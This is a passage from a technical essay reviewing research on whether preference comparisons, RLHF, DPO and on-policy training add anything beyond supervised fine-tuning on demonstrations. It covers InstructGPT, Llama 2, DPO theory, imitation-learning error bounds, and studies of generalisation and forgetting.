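| Reweighting, $\beta = 2$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Reweighting, $\beta = 1$ | 7% | 27% | 66% | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| SFT on the best only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.0 | 2.3 |

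Training only on the best answers gives the highest quality, but it discards 90% of the data and moves the model about twice as far from the original mix as reweighting with $\beta = 1$.

The example assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale, and that the mix already contains some excellent answers, since reweighting can't create any. Its most important assumption is that the scores are right. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a 9 to one in six of the mediocre answers, perhaps the long and confident ones. These overrated answers make up 10% of the original mix and 40% after reweighting with $\beta = 1$. The mean score is now 8.5, but the true mean is only 6.9, so most of the benefit is gone, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

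### InstructGPT

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT did much to establish this view. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to about 33,000. The researchers then compared four ways of using GPT-3: on its own, with a few examples in the prompt, after SFT, and after SFT followed by RLHF. To choose the examples for the prompt, two of the researchers held a small competition in which each spent an hour looking for the best ones.

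The contractors' preferences followed that order, from plain GPT-3 up to RLHF, with a clear gain at each step. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons, and to plain GPT-3 in 85%. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

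The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of rephrased research datasets, using about a million examples from each. Against the SFT model, which had learned from the contractors' demonstrations, the FLAN model won only about 30% of comparisons and the T0 model about 27%. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Choosing the right kind of demonstrations therefore mattered about as much as adding RLHF.

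More human effort went into the RLHF model than the SFT model in this experiment. The RLHF model used the demonstrations plus rankings for another 33,000 prompts. Nobody tested how the SFT model would have done if the contractors had spent that extra time writing more or better demonstrations. The result is good evidence that adding comparisons helped, but it doesn't show whether an hour of comparing helps more than an hour of writing.

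The results on toxic language were less favourable to RLHF. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote far more of it than GPT-3 did. The SFT model was the least toxic, but the contractors liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text, which would be less likely to offend.

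InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much, probably from the contractors who judged its outputs. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain things, and the researchers think the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

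### Graded quality and pass or fail

A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues had studied which tasks benefit from comparisons. They trained two kinds of models on nine datasets of better and worse answers. Imitation models were trained by SFT on the better answer in each pair, while preference models learned to score the better answer higher. Both then had to pick the better answer in pairs they had not seen. The imitation models picked the answer to which they assigned a higher probability per token.

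The preference models did much better on three datasets with graded quality: summaries of articles, plausible continuations of everyday events, and descriptions of more or less pleasant experiences. They also tended to gain more from larger models. There was little difference on the other six, where an answer is either right or wrong. These included Python functions that pass or fail their tests, the last word of a passage, and four sets of moral judgments.

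The researchers' explanation matches the worked example. When quality varies by degree, a developer who relies on imitation has to either train on many mediocre answers or discard most of the data. The developer avoids this tradeoff if answers only pass or fail, because every passing answer can be kept.

But the experiment mostly tested how well models rank answers, not how well they write them, and a model that has learned to write good summaries may not be good at judging which of two summaries is better. The two categories are also loose, as Askell and colleagues admit, since code that passes its tests can still be good or bad. Even on code, for some model sizes, the function that the preference model scored highest was less likely to work when it was chosen from a larger number of candidates.

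Yin, Ni and colleagues tested a similar idea on code that the models wrote themselves in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025). They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse programs. SFT used only the better program in each pair, while DPO used both. They expected SFT to be enough for correctness, security and tidy structure, where a tool can verify the best result. They expected adding DPO after SFT to help with speed, simplicity and brevity, where a still better program may always exist.

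The first prediction mostly came true. Before training, the largest Qwen model solved 20.8% of the test problems within five attempts. It solved 27.0% after SFT, 25.4% after DPO and 25.8% after SFT followed by DPO. SFT raised the models' security scores from 70–77% to 84–90%, and adding DPO changed them by at most about one point.

The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Adding DPO increased the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution in four of the six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500. In another model, Magicoder, the share fell from 21.0% to 18.4%. DPO did make correct programs more likely to be efficient in five of the six models, but some models wrote fewer correct programs overall. When the goal was simplicity rather than efficiency, SFT alone solved more problems in five of the six. Comparisons could help on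 a task with no verifiable best answer, but DPO won't necessarily produce the improvement.

### Do people judge better than they write?

Meta came to believe while developing its chat models that comparisons can teach a model things that demonstrations cannot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected 27,540 demonstrations and checked 180 of them against answers from the SFT model. The model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so Meta shifted effort to comparisons and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million. Its researchers explain that annotators write very differently, that SFT teaches the model their bad answers along with their good ones, and that even the best annotators' skill limits the model. The researchers expected annotators to be more consistent when comparing answers, including answers that none of them could have written.

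This is an observation from a large project, not a controlled measurement, since Meta doesn't report giving the same people both tasks and comparing the results. Judging also seems to be hard when the answers are close. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers. At OpenAI, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

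A comparison is also of limited use when both answers are bad. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. The model can still learn something from a preference for the less dangerous answer, but unlike a demonstration, the comparison doesn't give it an example of a safe one. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) describes a small experiment in which this may have mattered. DPO alone did no better than SFT, and the researchers found many pairs in their data whose answers seemed equally harmful. Their model had only 350 million parameters and went through the data once, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

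### Supervised training on judged answers

A developer can use judgments to choose which answers go into SFT, without reinforcement learning. Meta did this with rejection sampling for the early versions of Llama 2-Chat. Meta classes rejection sampling as a reinforcement learning algorithm, but each round of training is ordinary SFT. Only the later versions also used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

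Rejection sampling, also called best-of-$n$ filtering, is powerful if the scores are right. In the worked example, the best of 16 answers has quality 9 in 81% of cases, and its mean quality is 8.6. Unlike training on the best existing demonstrations, this gives the developer a new answer to every request, so no request drops out of the data. But filtering can damage abilities that the scores don't measure well. Meta's third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, and the company solved such problems by also including the best answers from earlier versions.

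Meta applied the same principle to context distillation, which it used to train the model to respond to hostile requests as if it had been given a safety prompt. Some answers became vague and preachy, especially where the original answer had already been good. Meta therefore kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, made filtering into a continuous process and compared it with PPO. Their method samples 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest reward, takes a training step and starts again with the updated model. The loss is

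$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of the selected answers and $\pi_0$ is the original model. Minimising the first term is SFT on the selected answers. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. When the researchers left it out, the rewards were at their highest but the model's answers became very similar to one another.

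SuperHF was much easier to get working than PPO. In a search over 100 settings, reward went up in 85% of the SuperHF runs but in only 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs broke down completely. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, SuperHF reached a higher reward than PPO. It also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate, while PPO made it less accurate.

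It is unclear how much we can conclude from this about reinforcement learning, because the PPO baseline may have been poor. The researchers spent months tuning it, but GPT-4 still rated both of their PPO models well below some simpler ones. One of those was fine-tuned on the preferred answers from about 50,000 comparisons, with no reward model. SuperHF had the best overall rating, but this simple model beat it in direct comparisons. SuperHF also took about six times as long to train as PPO.

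Both kinds of filtering discard the worse answers, but attribute-conditioned SFT keeps and labels them. In Quark, a method that Mukobi and colleagues describe, a reward model sorts answers into groups by score, and each group gets its own token. The language model trains on every answer together with its group's token, and is later given the top group's token when it answers users. Nvidia's SteerLM does much the same with several named attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, which a user can set separately. In the worked example, the model would train on all the demonstrations and then be asked for quality 9. It would learn about the subject from the mediocre answers without copying their quality. But only a tenth of the data would show it what quality 9 means, and mistaken labels would mislead it just as mistaken rewards do.

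### What DPO keeps and what it drops

DPO does not use PPO's separate reward model, newly generated answers, or value head (an extra part of the network that predicts future reward). But it keeps an implicit reward and still depends on what the preference data cover, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved a simple version of this last point in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. If an excellent answer never appears in the pairs, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. The theorem treats each answer separately, but a real model shares its weights across all answers and can generalise from one to another. Still, the DPO loss doesn't directly reward an answer that isn't in the data, whereas a model trained with RLHF can happen to generate such an answer and get a high score for it.

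Yin and colleagues show how far DPO's loss can be from what a developer wants. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only comparison in the data favours the first over the second. SFT on the preferred answer pushes its probability towards 1. DPO's loss, however, can reach zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the preferred answer less likely and the third, which nobody judged, more likely. In their experiments, the probability of the preferred programs fell during DPO. Shifting probability to an answer the model already favours helps if that answer is good and does harm if it isn't.

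Pan and colleagues also worked out which distribution DPO aims at. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are drawn independently, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and only $\pi_w$ remains, which is also the target of SFT on the preferred answers. In practice $\beta$ is often between 0.03 and 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between preferred and rejected answers. But for small $\beta$, the researchers showed that DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred answers plus a KL penalty if the preferred answers stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains.

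They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. For each request, a reward model ranked five answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures general conversation, and IFEval measures whether a model follows exact instructions. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Further training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
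| DPO, best answers against the model's own | 37.6 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
| DPO, best answers against the worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| DPO, low-quality answers against the worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 |

On general conversation, SFT on the best answers gave nearly all the benefit of DPO, and the quality of the preferred answers mattered far more than that of the rejected ones. This counts against the idea that a model needs examples of what to avoid. The idea gets more support from TruthfulQA and IFEval, where DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones beat SFT by five points and three points respectively. But even the SFT model depended on judgments, because a reward model had chosen its training data. On this evidence, the judgments are useful, and a developer can get much of their value by using them to select demonstrations.

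### Comparisons at matched data or cost

InstructGPT left open how a developer should divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this in *Balancing the Budget* with more than 1,000 training runs, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between the two in different proportions, using the demonstrations for SFT and the comparisons for DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following exact instructions and grade-school maths.

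With fewer than 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to do some SFT and use most of the rest for comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. Leaving out SFT altogether hurt results, because the base model often answered maths problems with a bare number, and DPO alone did not teach it to set out its steps properly. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on such tasks by 15 to 20%. In maths, where answers are either right or wrong, even the best division gave only modest gains over SFT alone.

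These results are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a comparison. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a demonstration cost Raghavendra and colleagues about 0.23 cents and a comparison about 0.11 cents. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. Comparisons therefore seem to save at most about half the cost of demonstrations, and may save nothing, so the case for them has to rest more on what they teach the model than on cost.

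The value of comparisons also depends on the behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. SFT improved this moderately, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DPO on matched data came close to a perfect score. This task has one specific and likely mistake, answering from memory instead of the text, and the rejected answers in DPO show the model that mistake. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same request against each other, barely helped because the starting model rarely answered from the text, which left little good behaviour to reward.

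In other cases the extra benefit is hard to detect. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) used human assessors to compare a model trained only with SFT to one also trained with DPO on carefully prepared pairs. The DPO model won more often, in 28.0% of the comparisons, but its lead was statistically inconclusive.

Whether DPO or RLHF works better may depend on how far training goes. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports an experiment with both on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. While the model was still close to its starting point, DPO won more comparisons than RLHF at the same KL divergence. As training continued, DPO kept getting better at predicting which answer in a held-out pair people had preferred, but the answers it wrote got worse. RLHF's answers kept improving over the range tested. A model can evidently get better at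 telling good answers from bad ones while getting worse at writing them, which is a reason for caution about the ranking experiments of Askell and colleagues.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), better preference data produced a gain of 8% in an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues, while using PPO instead of DPO produced a gain of only 2.5%.

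### When comparisons should add nothing

The reweighting formula makes it possible to say when comparisons are useless. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer, $s$ the score it gets and $t = 1/\beta$ the strength of the reweighting. As $t$ increases, mean quality changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(q, s),$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model gives at that strength. It is positive if better answers tend to get higher scores. At the start of the worked example it is 1.8, and with the judge who falls for some of the mediocre answers it is 1.4.

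The covariance is zero if all the model's answers get the same score. This happens when every demonstration is as good as the judge can recognise, or when the task has a definite right answer and the model always gives it. A developer who wants dates converted to a standard format can write a program to check the demonstrations, and doesn't need people to judge which correct date is better.

The covariance is also zero if the scores are unrelated to quality. This may happen because judges lack the expertise to evaluate an answer, or because the answers are so close that the choice is nearly random, as with the pairs that Meta's annotators could hardly separate. More comparisons of this kind don't help, and if the judges favor length or confidence instead, the covariance can become negative, in which case training makes the model worse.

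Training on pairs can be unnecessary even when the judgments are informative. If the preferred answers are excellent and the rejected ones are only duller versions of them, SFT on the preferred answers should work about as well, as it did for Pan and colleagues on general conversation. This no longer holds when the model is prone to a particular mistake, such as relying on its memory over the text it was given, because a set of correct answers may never address that mistake.

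## The view that a model must learn from its own outputs

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a model's mistakes, because the people who wrote them didn't make those mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding text of a well-written demonstration, but when it answers a user, it continues from its own text, including any errors. On this view, a model has to train on its own outputs to learn how to recover from its mistakes. The argument comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines can learn tasks by copying experts.

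### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of making an error it can't recover from. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

compared with about 10% for 100 tokens. If everything after the error is wrong too, the damage grows even faster, from about 5 bad tokens in 100 to about 370 in 1,000.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator chooses wrongly in situations the expert gets into, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost $J$ of the imitator $\pi$ is then at most

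$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make an error, and the other counts the steps that an error can spoil. The bound is tight, which means that on some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger and tested it on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner plays, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the data collected so far, including these corrections, and the process repeats. The extra loss is now about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most loss a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards.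 In driving, $u$ is small if the expert can steer the car back onto the road, but it can be as large as $T$ if the car has gone over a cliff, in which case DAgger has no advantage.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models unless they can backtrack, because a model can't delete a token it has written. But a model can write that its last step was wrong and try again, as reasoning models do. Whether it learns to do this from demonstrations depends on what they contain. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on the shortest correct solutions fail to learn backtracking, unlike models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. STAR-S, however, used supervised training alone to teach models to recover from flawed reasoning.

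### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a much better guarantee for the loss that SFT actually uses. If the expert always responds in the same way to the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of the expert's reward by at most

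$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward an answer can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. The length of the answer doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof uses the fact that the expert and the imitator have written the same text up to the first token on which they differ. The chance that they differ somewhere is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's answer or the imitator's. The SFT loss adds up to the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so training reduces this chance directly. Longer demonstrations also contain more evidence, so the error rate per token should fall as answers get longer rather than stay at 0.1%.

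The guarantee requires a model that can represent the expert exactly, a total reward that doesn't grow with length (such as one grade for the whole answer), and weights shared across all positions, as in a transformer. The guarantee is weaker when the expert's answers vary, as people's do. With 100 times as many demonstrations, the bound then shrinks to about a tenth of its size instead of a hundredth.

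Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. When they trained imitators to control a walking figure and play an Atari game, performance didn't get worse as the tasks got longer, but it did in a language task where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network to handle longer sequences.

The results are less encouraging for SFT when the model can't represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the model that next-token training finds with the best one available. If the best model's squared distance from the target distribution is $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training can find one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$ for answers of $H$ tokens, up to a fixed maximum. This could happen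 when a small model copies a large one. But the same barrier applies to every method that adds up a loss over tokens, including methods in which an expert corrects the learner's own outputs, so such a model would not necessarily benefit from training on its own outputs.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

RLHF also trains on the model's own outputs, but it has no expert to correct them. A reward model scores them instead, and it learned about people's preferences only from a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues point out that, by the data processing inequality from information theory, the reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. New outputs don't add any either, because no person has judged them.

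This is the reasoning behind their theorem that RLHF and DPO coincide under ideal conditions. In the simplest version, without a reference model, every language model $\pi$ defines a reward, the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the reward models can express exactly these functions, the one that best fits the comparisons is $r_\pi$ for some language model $\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers then makes each answer's probability proportional to $\exp(r_\pi)$, which gives $\pi$ again. Fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, would find the same $\pi$ without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

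In practice, training on the model's own outputs helped. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts. Every run used the DPO loss, the same human comparisons and the same starting SFT model. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and the online version's lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate when the researchers varied the amount of preference data. An online round also improved a model that had already finished offline training, with no new human data.

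They then tested possible explanations for the lead:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online models train for longer | Give offline training a second pass over the data | Online still ahead |
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty for both | Online still ahead |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of posts used for online training | Almost no further gain |
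| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the SFT model's summaries | An online round still improved the offline model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | Compare them with DPO's implicit reward | Better on familiar text too, so the cause lies elsewhere |

### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour a generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that recognising a good summary may take a simpler function than writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn to recognise good summaries from fewer examples than a model would need to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then searches only for language models that do well under this simple reward, while DPO searches among all language models. Because this claim is about what networks can learn from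 limited data, it could hold even where people find judging as hard as writing.

Two findings support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The explanation also predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests fit this prediction. When the summaries had only two words, online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at best. It gave no improvement when the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowledge of the reference, and a model with that knowledge can also write the reference out.

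These tests are clever but not conclusive. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement with any method, and ROUGE-L is unlike anything a user would care about. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If it is right, the model's own outputs are useful mainly for finding answers that a simple judge prefers. They should then help most in long tasks whose results are easy to check, and less where recognising a good answer is nearly as hard as writing one. The experiments also compare two ways of using preference data, so they don't show how either would do against SFT on excellent demonstrations.

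### A card game and a walk through New York

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then testing it under changed rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass points such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules, and each task had a text version and a version with images.

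| Task with new rules | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures are success rates for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation. SFT made the model worse in every case, while reinforcement learning improved it. The same happened when the rules stayed fixed but the images changed. With red cards instead of the black ones used in training, the success rate fell from 23.6% to 13.7% after SFT and rose to 41.2% after reinforcement learning.

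Reinforcement learning in these experiments started from a model that had already been through some SFT. Without that step, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the text card game failed because the base model's answers were too disorganised to score. Reinforcement learning also could not fix a model that had been through too much SFT. It relied on a checking program that reported the model's errors and let it try again. Performance under the new card rules rose by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

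Later work attributes much of SFT's weak generalization to the demonstrations. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can get every example right without reading the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during training removed this shortcut, and models then followed new instructions. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder problems, such as games with five cards and larger boards in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that another well-known comparison stopped SFT early. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the demonstrations.

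Not all later work finds that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT did about as well at mathematical reasoning when both trained on the same number of questions. But in the paper's theoretical analysis of a very simple model, reinforcement learning still does better on problems outside the training data, because exploring leads the model to spread its probability more evenly across answers. Chu and colleagues' result is good evidence that models learn narrow rules from narrow demonstrations, but given the experiments with varied demonstrations, it gives little reason to think that SFT can't teach general rules.

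### What the model forgets

A model can also lose old abilities while it learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the result was correct, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

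The researchers' explanation is that most tasks have many correct solutions, and training on the model's own outputs finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one style 30% of the time, a correct answer in another style 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If it learns from its own correct answers, it ends up using the two styles 75% and 25% of the time. The KL divergence from the original model is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.9$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If all the demonstrations use the rarer style, SFT produces an equally accurate model with a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

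To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. They then measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 across both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, compared with 0.71 for the language models. Changes in the weights or internal activations were much worse predictors.

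They then calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used those for SFT. The network trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network that had been through reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning itself. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if the developer can find demonstrations close to what the model would write. This is consistent with Harada and colleagues' finding that models learn best from text to which they already assign a high probability.

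Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, since it can also push the model away from bad answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other sources' answers | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |
| The model's own answers | SFT on its correct answers: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

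The source of the answers mattered, but the incorrect answers did not. This is the cleanest evidence for the view that a model should learn from its own outputs, though both methods that used the model's own outputs needed a checker to identify the correct ones.

### How much of this is about alignment

Only the summarisation study trained a model on human preferences. The other experiments used games, navigation, brackets, mathematics, chemistry, tool use and robots. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting partly with TruthfulQA and a test of following exact instructions, but none of their tests covered refusals or resistance to manipulation.

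The results may not transfer directly, because a program can check whether an equation equals 24 but not whether advice to a grieving user is kind and honest. Reinforcement learning would need a fallible judge to assess the advice, and might lose some of the advantage it had with a perfect one. The argument about forgetting is more likely to transfer, because a request for advice has many good answers and a developer's demonstrations may differ greatly from the ones the model would naturally give.

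### Getting a signal from demonstrations alone

A model's own outputs teach it nothing unless something distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones. If a model trains on a random sample of its own answers, the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The signal doesn't have to come from preference labels, however. Several methods construct one from demonstrations.

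SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer to the same request as the rejected one. It trains on these pairs with a loss like DPO's, then repeats the process with new answers from the improved model. Training stops improving the model once its answers look just like the demonstrations, which is also the goal of SFT. Swamy and colleagues proved that a simplified SPIN, with fresh samples and a linear loss instead of a logistic one, makes exactly the same average update as SFT, because the model's own outputs cancel out of the average, as in the equation above. Any advantage of the full method must therefore come from its other features, such as the logistic loss, which gives less weight to pairs the model already tells apart.

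Inverse reinforcement learning trains a separate reward model $r$ to score demonstrations above the model's own answers, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y)$$

under some limit on how complex or large $r$ can be. The language model then trains to raise its score, and the two steps alternate. The classic argument for this approach is that an expert's goal may be simpler than the expert's behaviour, which is the generation-verification gap again. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which interactive methods of this kind beat plain SFT. The risk is that the reward model learns to spot superficial signs of human writing, such as typing errors, and rewards those.

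*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) gets its reward from SFT itself. After ordinary fine-tuning, an answer's score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x),$$

so an answer that SFT made ten times as likely gets 2.3 points. PPO then trains the model on its own answers to raise this score. The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows what to expect. With the base model as the reference,

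$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{base}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the result is the SFT model, so reinforcement learning changes nothing. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that SFT made ten times as likely becomes 100 times as likely, before rescaling. The method can therefore strengthen what the model learned from a small set of demonstrations, but it will also exaggerate anything undesirable the model learned, such as hedging.

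In self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. The teacher sees a demonstration $d$ in its prompt and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training brings its predictions at each token closer to the teacher's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid d,x,y_{<t})\big).$$

This is context distillation with a different prompt for each request, applied to text the student has just written. The demonstration influences the answer without the model having to copy its wording. The method only works if the model does better with the demonstration in its prompt, so it shares the limits of in-context learning.

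A less drastic option is to change how much each demonstration counts. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update is equal to a reinforcement learning update that rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration. The reward is one divided by the probability that the model would have written that copy, so a demonstration the model would produce once in a million attempts gets a weight of a million. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier correction for improbable tokens and also reduces the weight of whole demonstrations that are improbable under the model. One that is a standard deviation harder than average counts for 37% as much. Later in training, the method can also replace a few of the hardest demonstrations with the model's own answers. It outperformed SFT on mathematics, but the published procedure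 does not check that the replacement answers are correct.

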